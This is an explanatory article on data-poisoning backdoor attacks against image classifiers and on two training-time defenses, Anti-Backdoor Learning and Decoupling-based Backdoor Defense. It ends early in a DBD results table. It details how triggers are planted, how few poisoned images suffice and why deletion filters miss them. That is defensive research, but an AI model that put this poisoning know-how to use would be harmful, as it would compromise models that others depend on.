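# Training clean models on poisoned data: Anti-Backdoor Learning and Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense

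## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor, and what the defender can do

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense (DBD) are methods for training an image classifier on data that someone may have tampered with. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Li, Koren and colleagues proposed ABL in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), and Huang, Li and colleagues proposed DBD in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022).

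A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a model. When an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer the attacker chose. On other images it behaves normally. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a detector for US traffic signs. They added training images of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note pasted on, and labeled them as speed limit signs. The trained model misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

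### From 5,000 altered pictures to a hidden rule

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 in each of ten classes such as airplanes, ships and frogs. Suppose an attacker picks "airplane" as the target class, the label that images carrying the trigger should receive. The attacker takes 5,000 pictures from the other nine classes, stamps a small square, the trigger, in the corner of each, changes their labels to "airplane" and puts them back. These 5,000 pictures are now poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate, their share of the training set, is 10%. The attacker's only remaining step is to hand over the dataset.

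Ordinary training on the poisoned data then plants the backdoor. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every class. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the prediction fits the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to the label y in the dataset. An untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 (using the natural logarithm). The loss approaches zero as p(y) approaches 1.

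That formula doesn't depend on whether the label is true. If an image of a frog with a square in the corner is labeled "airplane", the network can lower its loss on that image only by raising the probability of "airplane". The frog's own features don't help with this, because thousands of other frogs in the dataset are labeled "frog". But every image with the square is labeled "airplane", so the network can fit all 5,000 of them by learning that one small visual feature.

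Li and colleagues describe training on poisoned data as learning two tasks at once. The total loss is the loss on the clean examples plus the loss on the poisoned ones, and standard training minimizes the sum, so the model learns both tasks well. Gu and colleagues found traces of the second task in the trained networks. In a digit classifier backdoored with a trigger in the bottom right corner of the image, some first-layer filters appeared to respond only to the trigger. In their traffic sign model, groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

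Two numbers measure how well an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Huang and colleagues compute ASR only over images that do not already belong to the target class, which leaves 9,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR over all of them. Under that definition, a flawless classifier would score 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class. The difference matters little when an attack succeeds, but it can affect comparisons between defenses with low reported ASRs.

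With a BadNets-style trigger and a 10% poisoning rate, Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 85.43%, against 89.12% for the same kind of network trained on untouched data, but someone who has never had a clean copy of the dataset can't make that comparison. Huang and colleagues used a larger network, a 5% poisoning rate and a smaller trigger of two by two pixels. They still measured an ASR of 100%, with clean accuracy at 94.92%. In a separate test of trigger sizes, a single-pixel trigger reached an ASR of 92.13%.

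### The attacks by name

The BadNets attack uses a visible patch like this square as its trigger. Most later attacks poison the data in the same way but use a different trigger, usually one that is harder to see.

The Blend attack lays a faint second picture over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, define each new pixel as α times the pattern plus (1 − α) times the original. With α at 0.1, an image pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern pixel of brightness 50 becomes 185, a change few people would notice. The attacker can also use a faint pattern in the training data and a stronger one later to activate the backdoor.

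*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger instead of an added pattern. The attacker draws random shifts for a coarse grid of points, smooths them into a gentle distortion of the whole image, and applies the same distortion to every poisoned image. In the paper's human inspection test, the warped set fooled people on 28% of images, compared with less than 8% for each of four earlier kinds of trigger. The attacker also adds correctly labelled images with other, random warps to the training data, so that the network learns to respond to this particular warp rather than to warping in general.

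Input-aware triggers, also called dynamic triggers, differ for each image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) train a second network to generate a trigger from each image. On CIFAR-10, these triggers succeeded 99.32% of the time. When they applied a trigger made for one image to another, the model still gave the correct label 88.16% of the time. This is a problem for any defense that searches for one pattern common to all the poisoned images.

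All of these attacks normally leave wrong labels behind, so a person checking the images labeled "airplane" would find frogs among them. A clean-label attack avoids this by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. But a network can classify those images by the airplanes themselves, so it is unlikely to learn the square. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, therefore distort the airplanes before adding the square. Another survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), explains that the distortion pushes the images toward other classes, which makes them harder to learn. They still look like airplanes to a person, but the network can now classify them more easily by the square.

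A clean-label attacker on CIFAR-10 can poison at most 10% of the training data, because the attack alters only images of the target class, which has 5,000 of the 50,000 training images. Huang and colleagues altered a quarter of the target class, 1,250 images, and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 99% on an undefended model. *Narcissus* (2022), a later clean-label attack, needs to poison only 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a dataset of this size.

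### What each side controls

ABL and DBD share a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can do. The attacker can alter the training data in any way but cannot change the network's design, the loss function or any other part of training. The defender controls the whole training process but does not know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate or whether the dataset is poisoned at all. A company that trains its own models on images it scraped or bought is in the defender's position.

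The defender also has no trusted clean dataset, which is a demanding restriction because many other defenses need one. Two of the rival methods in DBD's experiments did, so Huang and colleagues gave them a clean sample equal to 5% of the training set. The experimenters can measure the finished model's ASR because they planted the trigger, but a defender with neither the trigger nor clean data cannot.

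Several of the attacks above originally assumed that the attacker controls training. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who outsources training to a dishonest contractor, and WaNet and the input-aware attack were also designed for an attacker with full control. Both defense papers had to adapt these attacks to work through poisoned data alone. Li and colleagues took the trigger generator from the input-aware attack and used it only to poison data. Huang and colleagues noticed that WaNet changes only the data, and re-implemented it on that basis. Their version lost little effectiveness on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 98.64%. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger images, a warp built on the original coarse grid reached only 6.87%, and they had to use a much finer grid to reach 96.22%. An attack that works on one dataset may need considerable tuning on another, and the attacker in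 this threat model cannot observe training.

The threat model does not cover people who download an already trained model from a stranger. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that nearly 60% of the defenses work on a model after training. ABL and DBD are among the 33% that work during training.

### Why deleting suspicious images is often not enough

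One defence is to find the planted images, delete them and train as usual. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry (2018) proposed a filter that finds them by the trace they leave in a trained network's features, the numbers the network computes for each image before it decides on a label. Within each class, the filter finds the direction along which the features vary most and discards the images that lie furthest out along it. Tran and colleagues reported that it removed many of the corrupted examples, often all of them, and brought errors on triggered images to within 1% of those of a cleanly trained network.

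Huang and colleagues got a very different result. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 (2.5% for the clean-label attack), ran the filter, and trained a new model on the remaining images. They did the same with activation clustering, another filter, which groups each class's images by their features and removes the suspicious group.

| Attack | Poisoned examples planted | Left by spectral signatures | ASR after spectral signatures | ASR after activation clustering | Clean accuracy after activation clustering |
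|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 1,186 | 99.99% | 0% | 85.90% |
| Blend | 2,500 | 2,067 | 99.18% | 0% | 77.17% |
| WaNet | 2,500 | 2,400 | 99.00% | 99.02% | 84.60% |
| Clean-label | 1,250 | 1,115 | 99.86% | 99.75% | 75.95% |

Filtering with spectral signatures removed 15,000 images, 30% of the dataset, but left 1,186 of the 2,500 BadNets examples. A model trained on the remaining images learned the backdoor as strongly as one trained on the unfiltered dataset.

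This failure is partly due to the limit on how many examples the filter removes. Spectral signatures needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, and it removes one and a half times that number from every class. Huang and colleagues set the bound at 1,000, so the filter could remove at most 1,500 images from the target class, which held all 2,500 poisoned ones, and at least 1,000 of those had to remain. Of the 1,500 images it did remove from that class, 87.6% were poisoned. Setting the bound to the true figure of 2,500 would have meant discarding 3,750 images per class, three quarters of the dataset, and a defender in this threat model does not know the true figure.

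The filter is inaccurate against the subtler triggers. Among the images it removed from the target class, only 29% were poisoned under Blend and 1% under WaNet. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, found much the same with their own clean-label attack, in which the training images do not show the trigger. They told the filter which class to search and let it flag 135 of 800 images; 100 of the 800 were poisoned. For most of the class pairs they tried, it caught no poisoned images.

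Deleting suspicious examples can work against some attacks. Activation clustering removed every poisoned example in the BadNets and Blend attacks and brought the attack success rate to zero. But it also removed so much good data that clean accuracy fell from about 94% without any filter to 85.90% and 77.17%. It did nothing against WaNet or the clean-label attack.

Deletion has to be nearly complete because an attack needs very few of the poisoned examples to remain. Li and colleagues remark that several powerful attacks, including the input-aware attack, can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. In the running case of 5,000 planted airplanes, a filter that catches 98% leaves 100. Li and colleagues also found that four of the six attacks they compared came close to 100% ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images. Earlier, Chen and colleagues had reached an ASR above 90% with 57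 poisoned pictures in a face recognition dataset of around 600,000 photographs. Each poisoned picture had a pair of purple sunglasses pasted on.

Li and colleagues also tested deletion directly by removing the 500 most suspicious images from a CIFAR-10 set with 5,000 BadNets examples and retraining from scratch. The ASR stayed at 100%, since at least 4,500 poisoned images remained. When they removed 10,000 images instead, the ASR fell to 11.21%. Deletion can therefore protect against a simple patch, but the defender loses a fifth of the data.

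ABL and DBD change the training instead. ABL picks out a small set of images that the network learns suspiciously fast, then makes the network unlearn them. DBD first learns image features without labels, and only then decides which labels to trust.

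## Anti-Backdoor Learning: isolating what is learned too fast, then unlearning it

Networks usually learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and ABL uses that difference to find them. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and trained a small network, WideResNet-16-1, on each version. They tracked the average loss on the poisoned and clean images separately. The poisoned loss fell faster under all nine attacks, and under six it was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the training data). The three slower attacks were SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays faint sine-wave stripes, and two attacks that target the network's internal features.

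The loss fell fastest under the attacks with the highest attack success rate (ASR). With BadNets, it also fell faster as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5% and then to 10%.

### Why an effective trigger is easy to learn

Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this. Attackers want to alter as few images as possible, but if the trigger were hard to learn, the attack would fail unless they poisoned far more of the data.

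A later experiment suggests how easy the trigger is to learn. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a WideResNet-16-1 a two-layer shortcut from the image directly to the final classifier. In the first epochs, under five attacks, the shortcut had a higher ASR and a lower clean accuracy than the main network. Their explanation is that clean images are varied and need many features, while poisoned images share a similar trigger that a few neurons can link to the target class.

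Theory also offers some support for the link between a low poisoning rate and a strong trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives the exact relationship for a model with a single artificial neuron. If the model's features are fixed, an attacker who cuts the share of poisoned examples by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model adapts its features to the data, as modern networks do, the required strength grows only with the fourth root of that factor, so the same cut needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. The trade-off is therefore milder than older theory suggested. The analysis covers the trained model, not the speed of learning, so it supports only part of the argument.

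Later papers report limits to the original observation. According to *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), it typically holds for strong attacks, with large triggers and high poisoning rates, but not for weak ones. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports a rapid drop only when the attack has a single target class.

### Isolation: holding clean images near a loss of 0.5

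Training for a while and then setting aside the images with the lowest loss is the simplest way to use the difference in speed, but it works badly. The loss curves show averages, so some poisoned images can still have a high loss, and after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low one. When Li and colleagues took the 500 lowest-loss images after 20 epochs of training on the BadNets dataset, only 26% were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected from a random draw.

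ABL therefore changes the loss during those 20 epochs so that the clean images cannot catch up. Li and colleagues call the technique local gradient ascent. It replaces the ordinary cross-entropy loss ℓ of each image with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

Here γ is a threshold, and the sign is +1 when ℓ is above it and −1 when ℓ is below it. Anti-Backdoor Learning used γ = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, for the label in the dataset.

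Suppose the network gives a correctly labeled picture of a frog a probability of 0.40 for "frog". The loss is 0.92, which is above the threshold, so the sign is positive and the next training step raises the probability as usual. If a second frog picture has already reached 0.90, its loss of 0.11 is below the threshold, so the sign is negative and training minimizes −ℓ. The next step therefore raises the loss and pushes the probability of "frog" back down. The loss of a clean image that the network learns gradually will keep crossing the threshold in both directions and stay close to it.

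The same formula applies to poisoned images, so it isn't obvious why their losses don't also hover near 0.5. Li and colleagues say that these losses fall fast enough to escape. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, likewise write that the rule holds slowly falling losses near that value and keeps the others away from it.

The shape of cross-entropy suggests why speed would matter. A training step pushes the network's raw score for the label with a force proportional to 1 − p, where p is the label's current probability. A clean image drifting across the threshold, where p is about 0.61, is pushed back with a force of 0.39. A poisoned image whose loss falls almost to zero within a few steps can reach a p of 0.99, where the force is only 0.01, so it tends to stay there. The separation would be greater still in code that applied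 the rule to the average loss of a batch, because the clean images would hold the average up while the loss on the poisoned ones went to zero.

After 20 epochs, ABL sorts all 50,000 images by loss and sets aside the lowest 1%, a share called the isolation rate. In the BadNets test, all 500 of these images were poisoned. Precision was also 100% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, and on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 89% and 21% without the new loss. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 also gave 100%. A higher threshold widens the gap between clean and poisoned images, but it can make training unstable and stop the network from learning the clean images properly. Li and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might be able to keep the loss on poisoned images high, though they knew of no way to do so without controlling the training.

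Those precision figures are for BadNets, whose trigger is among the easiest to learn. In a wider comparison on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used the two filters from the previous section, activation clustering and spectral signatures, to pick out the same 1%. Both filters did well against BadNets and the Trojan attack, which uses a watermark-like trigger, but poorly against four attacks with more complex triggers. ABL was more precise than either filter against all six attacks.

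ABL needs only a small sample that is nearly all poisoned, whereas a deletion filter must find every poisoned image. Chen, Wu and Zhou point out that some poisoned images keep a high loss and that average loss differs between classes, so a single ranking by loss cannot reliably find them all. They still use ABL's loss for the first step of their own defense. They take the 1% of images with the lowest loss as examples of poisoned data and the 20% with the highest loss as examples of clean data, then search for the remaining poisoned images by comparing features.

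Li and colleagues also tried flooding, an older technique against overfitting that uses the loss |ℓ − b| + b, with b set to 0.5. It isolated poisoned images about as well as local gradient ascent, but the final results were slightly worse against Blend and the input-aware attack. As written, the two formulas have the same slope except at the threshold, so the difference in results probably comes from the implementation or from chance. BackdoorBench's *defense.abl*, a public implementation of ABL, lets the user choose either loss.

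### Unlearning: why 500 images can be enough

By this point the network has learned the backdoor, since ABL can recognize poisoned images only once the network has learned them. In the running case, 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images are now in the isolated set. The other 4,500 are still in the supposedly clean set, where they make up 9% of 49,500 images. ABL then trains the network on a second loss, which Li and colleagues call global gradient ascent:

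(average ℓ over the remaining images) − (average ℓ over the isolated images)

Minimizing the first average trains the network in the ordinary way on the remaining data, including the 4,500 poisoned images. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the probability of "airplane" on the isolated images instead of raising it, and there is no threshold at which this stops.

One half of the formula strengthens the backdoor while the other weakens it. But all 5,000 poisoned images share one trigger and one target class, so the network can fit them all with a single rule, and weakening that rule on 500 images weakens it on the rest. Li and colleagues consider this dependence on one target class a general weakness of backdoor attacks.

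The averaging also helps, because poisoned images account for 9% of the first average and 100% of the second. If the network has the same loss ℓ on every triggered image, these images contribute 0.09ℓ − ℓ, or −0.91ℓ, to the total, which keeps falling as ℓ grows. Minimizing the total therefore pushes the probability of "airplane" on triggered images toward zero.

Li and colleagues tested ten other ways to remove the BadNets backdoor at the same 1% isolation rate. Some altered the isolated images or their labels, and others discarded those images and retrained some or all of the network on the rest. All ten left the ASR at 99.92% or higher, while ABL reduced it to 3.04%. Assigning random classes to all 500 isolated images, for example, still leaves about nine in ten triggered images labeled "airplane", so a network that fits the data well will still predict "airplane" when the trigger is present.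 Shuffling the labels among the 500 images does even less, because nearly all of them already had the same label.

Some of these methods worked better at an isolation rate of 20%. Relabeling the isolated images with a model trained on the rest lowered the ASR to 21.26%. Fine-tuning only the last layers lowered it to 22.33%, but clean accuracy fell to 77.65%. At that rate, at least half of the 10,000 isolated images are clean. For ABL, a higher isolation rate lowers the ASR further but makes the network unlearn more clean data. Li and colleagues found that rates below 5% worked reasonably well against six attacks.

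*Don't Shift the Trigger*, a later paper, reports that plain gradient ascent moves the trigger's effect to other classes instead of removing it. The unlearning loss trains the network not to label a triggered frog as an airplane, but doesn't train it to label the image as a frog. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), which sets out the same loss that ABL uses, explains that lowering the probability of the target class raises the relative probability of the others. ASR cannot reveal this shift, because a model that classified every triggered image as a ship would have an ASR of zero for "airplane". Li and colleagues measured only ASR and clean accuracy, so their results cannot rule this out.

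The unlearning step also works without the isolation step. Li and colleagues applied it to models that already had a backdoor, using 500 clean images and likely triggers that Neural Cleanse reconstructed from the trained models. This reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 0.12% and 5.33% for four attacks. This version needs a small trusted dataset, which the defender in ABL's main setting doesn't have.

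### The training schedule

The paper's formula has two stages, with a switch from isolation to unlearning after epoch 20 of 100. The schedule that Li and colleagues actually ran has three:

| Epochs | Training data | Loss | Learning rate on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All images | Local gradient ascent | 0.1 |
| 60 | All images | Ordinary cross-entropy | Not stated |
| 20 | Isolated 1%, plus the remaining images in the formula | Global gradient ascent | 0.0001 |

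The 60 ordinary epochs restore the clean accuracy that the threshold held back, but they also give the network more time to learn the backdoor, because the training data still includes every poisoned image. Removing the backdoor therefore depends entirely on the last 20 epochs, where the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a thousandth of its initial value.

Such small steps make sense because gradient ascent can be unstable. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Gradient ascent removed the backdoors but often overshot, substantially reducing clean accuracy.

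The timing of the switch matters less. Li and colleagues tried isolating the images after 10, 20, 30 and 40 epochs. For BadNets the final ASR stayed between 1.12% and 4.05%, and for the input-aware attack between 18.46% and 25.33%.

Other descriptions of ABL differ on the middle stage. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes it as using only the images left after isolation, and BackdoorBench makes it optional. Published results for "ABL" may therefore come from somewhat different procedures.

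### Results in 2021

Li and colleagues tested ABL against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, five on GTSRB and four on the ImageNet subset, with a poisoning rate of 10% and an isolation rate of 1%.

| Dataset | Average ASR, undefended | Average ASR, ABL | Average clean accuracy, undefended | Average clean accuracy, ABL | Accuracy on wholly clean data, undefended | Accuracy on wholly clean data, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
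| CIFAR-10 | 97.73% | 7.69% | 83.55% | 84.76% | 89.12% | 88.41% |
| GTSRB | 99.38% | 7.27% | 96.80% | 95.25% | 97.87% | 96.41% |
| ImageNet subset | 99.63% | 6.00% | 85.53% | 86.87% | 89.93% | 88.31% |

The best of three rival defenses, Neural Attention Distillation, had an average ASR of 20.40% on CIFAR-10, even though it used a clean sample equal to 5% of the data. The last two columns matter to a defender who doesn't know whether the dataset is poisoned. If it isn't, ABL isolates and unlearns 500 clean images, which lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

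Data augmentation may explain some or all of ABL's advantage in clean accuracy over undefended models trained on poisoned data from CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset. Augmentation randomly crops, flips and masks parts of the training images, which tends to improve accuracy. ABL used it during its 60 ordinary epochs, but Li and colleagues trained the undefended backdoored models without it because it weakens the backdoor.

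ABL also did worse than its average against some attacks. On CIFAR-10, the ASR under ABL was 16.23% for Blend, 18.46% for the input-aware attack and 29.81% for the composite attack, which builds its trigger from a mixture of ordinary image features. Neural Attention Distillation did much better against Blend, at 4.56%. Li and colleagues suspect that faint overlays are hard to isolate because clean images can contain similar patterns. They offer the same explanation for SIG, but ABL reduced SIG's ASR to 0.09% on CIFAR-10, so the explanation must be incomplete.

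ABL adds little computing time. On CIFAR-10, the isolation step took about 230 seconds and standard training took about 40 minutes, so ABL added just under 10%. On the ImageNet subset, it added about 3%.

Li and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate while keeping the isolation rate at 1%. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL reduced the ASR from 100% to 4.98% for BadNets, 16.11% for Trojan, 25.74% for the input-aware attack and 27.28% for Blend. With 70% poisoned, the ASR after ABL was still only 5.02% for BadNets, but it was 29.29% for Trojan, 69.36% for the input-aware attack and 62.28% for Blend. Li and colleagues say that a dataset this heavily poisoned should not be used for training.

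Low poisoning rates are a more realistic concern. The lowest poisoning rate at which Li and colleagues reported results for ABL was 1%, where it held all six attacks tested to an ASR of 13.36% or less, and BadNets to 3.01%. At 0.5%, which is still enough for several attacks to work, only 250 images would be poisoned, so at least half of the 500 that ABL isolates would be clean.

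## Decoupling-based Backdoor Defense: learning features before labels

ABL lets a network learn the backdoor and then removes it. DBD tries to stop the backdoor from forming by first training most of the network without labels.

Most of an image classifier's layers form a feature extractor, which computes an image's features. The last layers turn those features into class probabilities. Ordinary training uses the labels to adjust both parts together, and Huang and colleagues argue that this is the main reason backdoor attacks succeed.

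### Where poisoned images end up

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 datasets poisoned with either BadNets or a clean-label attack. They plotted each image's features using t-SNE, which turns long lists of numbers into points on a flat map. Under both attacks, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster. When they trained the same kind of network on the same images without labels, that cluster disappeared. Under BadNets, each poisoned image then lay close to unpoisoned images of its true class.

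The labels account for much of the difference. In training with labels, giving a triggered frog and a triggered ship similar features lowers the training loss, because both are labeled "airplane". Without labels, nothing in the training connects the square with airplanes, and the frog still looks like other frogs.

Because t-SNE distorts distances, these plots are only suggestive. The number of poisoned images that later pass DBD's filter is better evidence.

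### Training the feature extractor without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a feature extractor on a task made from the images themselves. DBD uses SimCLR, a method introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith et al., 2020). SimCLR makes two copies of each image in a batch and applies a different random crop, color distortion and blur to each. DBD uses batches of 512 images, so for each of the 1,024 copies, the network must pick out the other copy of the same image from the remaining 1,023.

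The loss for copy i and its partner j is

−log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every copy k except i itself. Each z is a list of numbers that the network computes for one copy. The function sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, from −1 to 1, and the constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the right partner, so this is ordinary cross-entropy with 1,023 candidates in place of ten classes. If all the candidates were equally similar, the loss would be log 1,023, or 6.93. It falls as the features of the two partners become more alike and those of the other copies less so.

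A small extra network computes z from the features during training, and SimCLR discards it afterwards. DBD keeps the feature extractor.

This loss doesn't directly pull the features of two different frog images together, but images that look alike tend to get similar features anyway. In the SimCLR paper, Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the finished features and reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, which matched a standard network trained with labels.

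Removing the labels might not keep the trigger out of the features, because the trigger could help with the matching task. In the running case, a batch of 512 would contain about 51 images with the square. If the square survived in both copies of an image, the network could use it to rule out about 90% of the wrong candidates. Chen and colleagues identified a similar shortcut in clean data. Crops from one image usually share a color distribution, so a network could match them by color alone unless color distortion removes that clue.

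Huang and colleagues say that these alterations also damage the trigger, so the network cannot learn it. This is plausible for a small square, which a crop can cut out, and for a faint overlay, which blur and color changes can disrupt. It is less clear why the alterations would erase WaNet's smooth warp.

The plots came from networks trained for 1,000 epochs, but DBD uses only 100 to save time. Huang and colleagues accepted the shorter training because they wanted an extractor that had not learned the trigger, rather than the best possible extractor. When they replaced SimCLR with two other self-supervised methods, MoCo-V2 and BYOL, the attack success rate (ASR) of the finished models stayed at or below 1.30%.

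### Choosing which labels to trust

DBD now freezes the feature extractor and trains only the last layers for 10 epochs, using all the images and their labels from the dataset. A cat image with the trigger, labeled "airplane", still has the features of a cat, and thousands of clean cat images with similar features are labeled "cat". The poisoned image therefore looks like an ordinary labeling mistake, and DBD uses a loss designed for such mistakes.

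That loss is symmetric cross-entropy, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, built by adding a reverse term to the usual one. Ordinary cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the network's probabilities and weights it by the label. The reverse term takes the logarithm of the label and weights it by the network's probabilities. A label gives one class a value of 1 and the others 0, and log 0 is undefined, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a negative constant, −C. The reverse term then simplifies to C·(1 − p(y)), where p(y) is the probability of the label in the dataset. DBD's full loss is

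0.1 · (−log p(y)) + C · (1 − p(y))

Wang and colleagues used C = 4 in their main CIFAR-10 experiments. The table applies that value to a clean cat image and a triggered one, using invented probabilities. As before, the "push" is the force on the network's raw score for the label.

| Image | Label | p(y) | Cross-entropy | Reverse term | Push, cross-entropy | Push, symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
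| Clean cat | "cat" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Triggered cat | "airplane" | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.92 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Under ordinary cross-entropy, the mislabeled cat produces a gradient almost ten times as large as the clean one does, so training keeps moving the network toward the wrong label. Symmetric cross-entropy reduces the mislabeled cat's gradient to about half the clean one's. The reverse term adds C·p(y)·(1 − p(y)) to the gradient, which is close to zero when the network gives the label almost no probability.

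Wang and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. Accuracy rose from 78.70% to 85.34% when the wrong labels were random, but only from 78.51% to 80.64% when they followed a fixed pattern, such as birds labeled as airplanes. Poisoned labels are closer to the fixed pattern because they are all the same class.

After the 10 epochs, DBD ranks all 50,000 images by loss and keeps the labels of the 25,000 images with the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues call these images high-credible examples. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* attributes most of the separation between clean and poisoned images to the reverse term. Both terms fall whenever p(y) rises, so either one would rank a given trained model's images in the same order. The reverse term's benefit for DBD must therefore come from its effect on training.

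The filter let few poisoned images through. Of the 25,000 trusted images, 8 were poisoned under BadNets, 6 under Blend, 38 under WaNet and 13 under the clean-label attack. A random half would have contained 1,250, or 625 for the clean-label attack. But the filter also discarded many good labels. Under BadNets, about 22,500 clean images ended up in the untrusted half.

### Why a low loss means opposite things in ABL and DBD

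ABL treats the images with the lowest loss as probably poisoned, while DBD treats them as the most trustworthy. Both assumptions can hold because the two methods measure the loss on differently trained networks.

ABL uses the labels from the start, so the network can learn the trigger, the easiest cue for "airplane". Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, confirmed this pattern for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the Blend attack. The network's predictions quickly became confident on the poisoned images, although the difference from clean images shrank toward the end of training.

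DBD learns and freezes the features before it uses any labels. If the features do not represent the trigger, the last layers cannot use it. For a poisoned cat image labeled "airplane", the easy cue is then the cat's shape, which leads the last layers to predict "cat", so the label "airplane" gets a high loss.

In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) showed the same images switching from one pattern to the other. They trained a network on a BadNets dataset, using only the labels they trusted and treating the other images as unlabeled. The poisoned images had a high loss, as did clean images that were hard to classify. They then copied the network and trained the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with all its labels. The loss on the poisoned images fell to zero, much faster than the loss on the hard clean images.

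Only the last three layers of the copy could change during that epoch, so freezing the early layers may give little protection if several later ones can still learn the trigger. DBD freezes everything except the final fully connected layers.

### Guessing the other labels

A classifier built on frozen features is not very accurate, so DBD discards the labels of the untrusted half and trains the whole network for another 190 epochs on CIFAR-10. It uses *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), a method for learning from labeled and unlabeled images together.

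MixMatch guesses a label for each unlabeled image without using its original label, which the attacker may have changed. It makes two randomly flipped and cropped copies of the image, averages the network's predictions for them, and then sharpens the average by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose the average for a cat image containing the trigger is 60% "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% "airplane". After sharpening, the guess is 78% "cat", 20% "dog" and 2% "airplane".

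MixMatch then blends random pairs of images, along with their given or guessed labels, and trains on the blends. The loss is cross-entropy for the labeled part plus a weighted squared error for the unlabeled part. Berthelot and colleagues chose squared error because it has an upper limit, so a badly wrong guess does less damage.

When the guessed labels are right, this step trains the network to classify a cat with a square as a cat, which ABL's unlearning loss does not do. But the network itself produces these labels. If it already linked the square to airplanes, MixMatch would label the cat "airplane" and strengthen the backdoor.

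Losing half the labels does not necessarily reduce accuracy much. Using a different network, Berthelot and colleagues reached an error rate of 6.24% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, compared with 4.17% with all 50,000. However, their labeled images were a random sample, while DBD's trusted half is skewed toward images that are easy to classify.

DBD ranks the images again after every epoch and selects a new trusted half. A hard but correctly labeled image can regain its label as the network improves, and a poisoned image in the trusted half can lose its label. The reverse can also happen if the network begins to learn the trigger.

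Huang and colleagues kept 50% of the labels in all their main experiments. The ASR was close to zero at every percentage they tested, and accuracy stayed fairly high even at 30%. They warn that keeping a very large share of the labels could leave enough poisoned images labeled to recreate the backdoor.

### Results in 2022

The main experiments poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2.5% for the clean-label attack.

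| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, DBD | ASR, undefended | ASR, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 94.92% | 92.41% | 100% | 0.96% |
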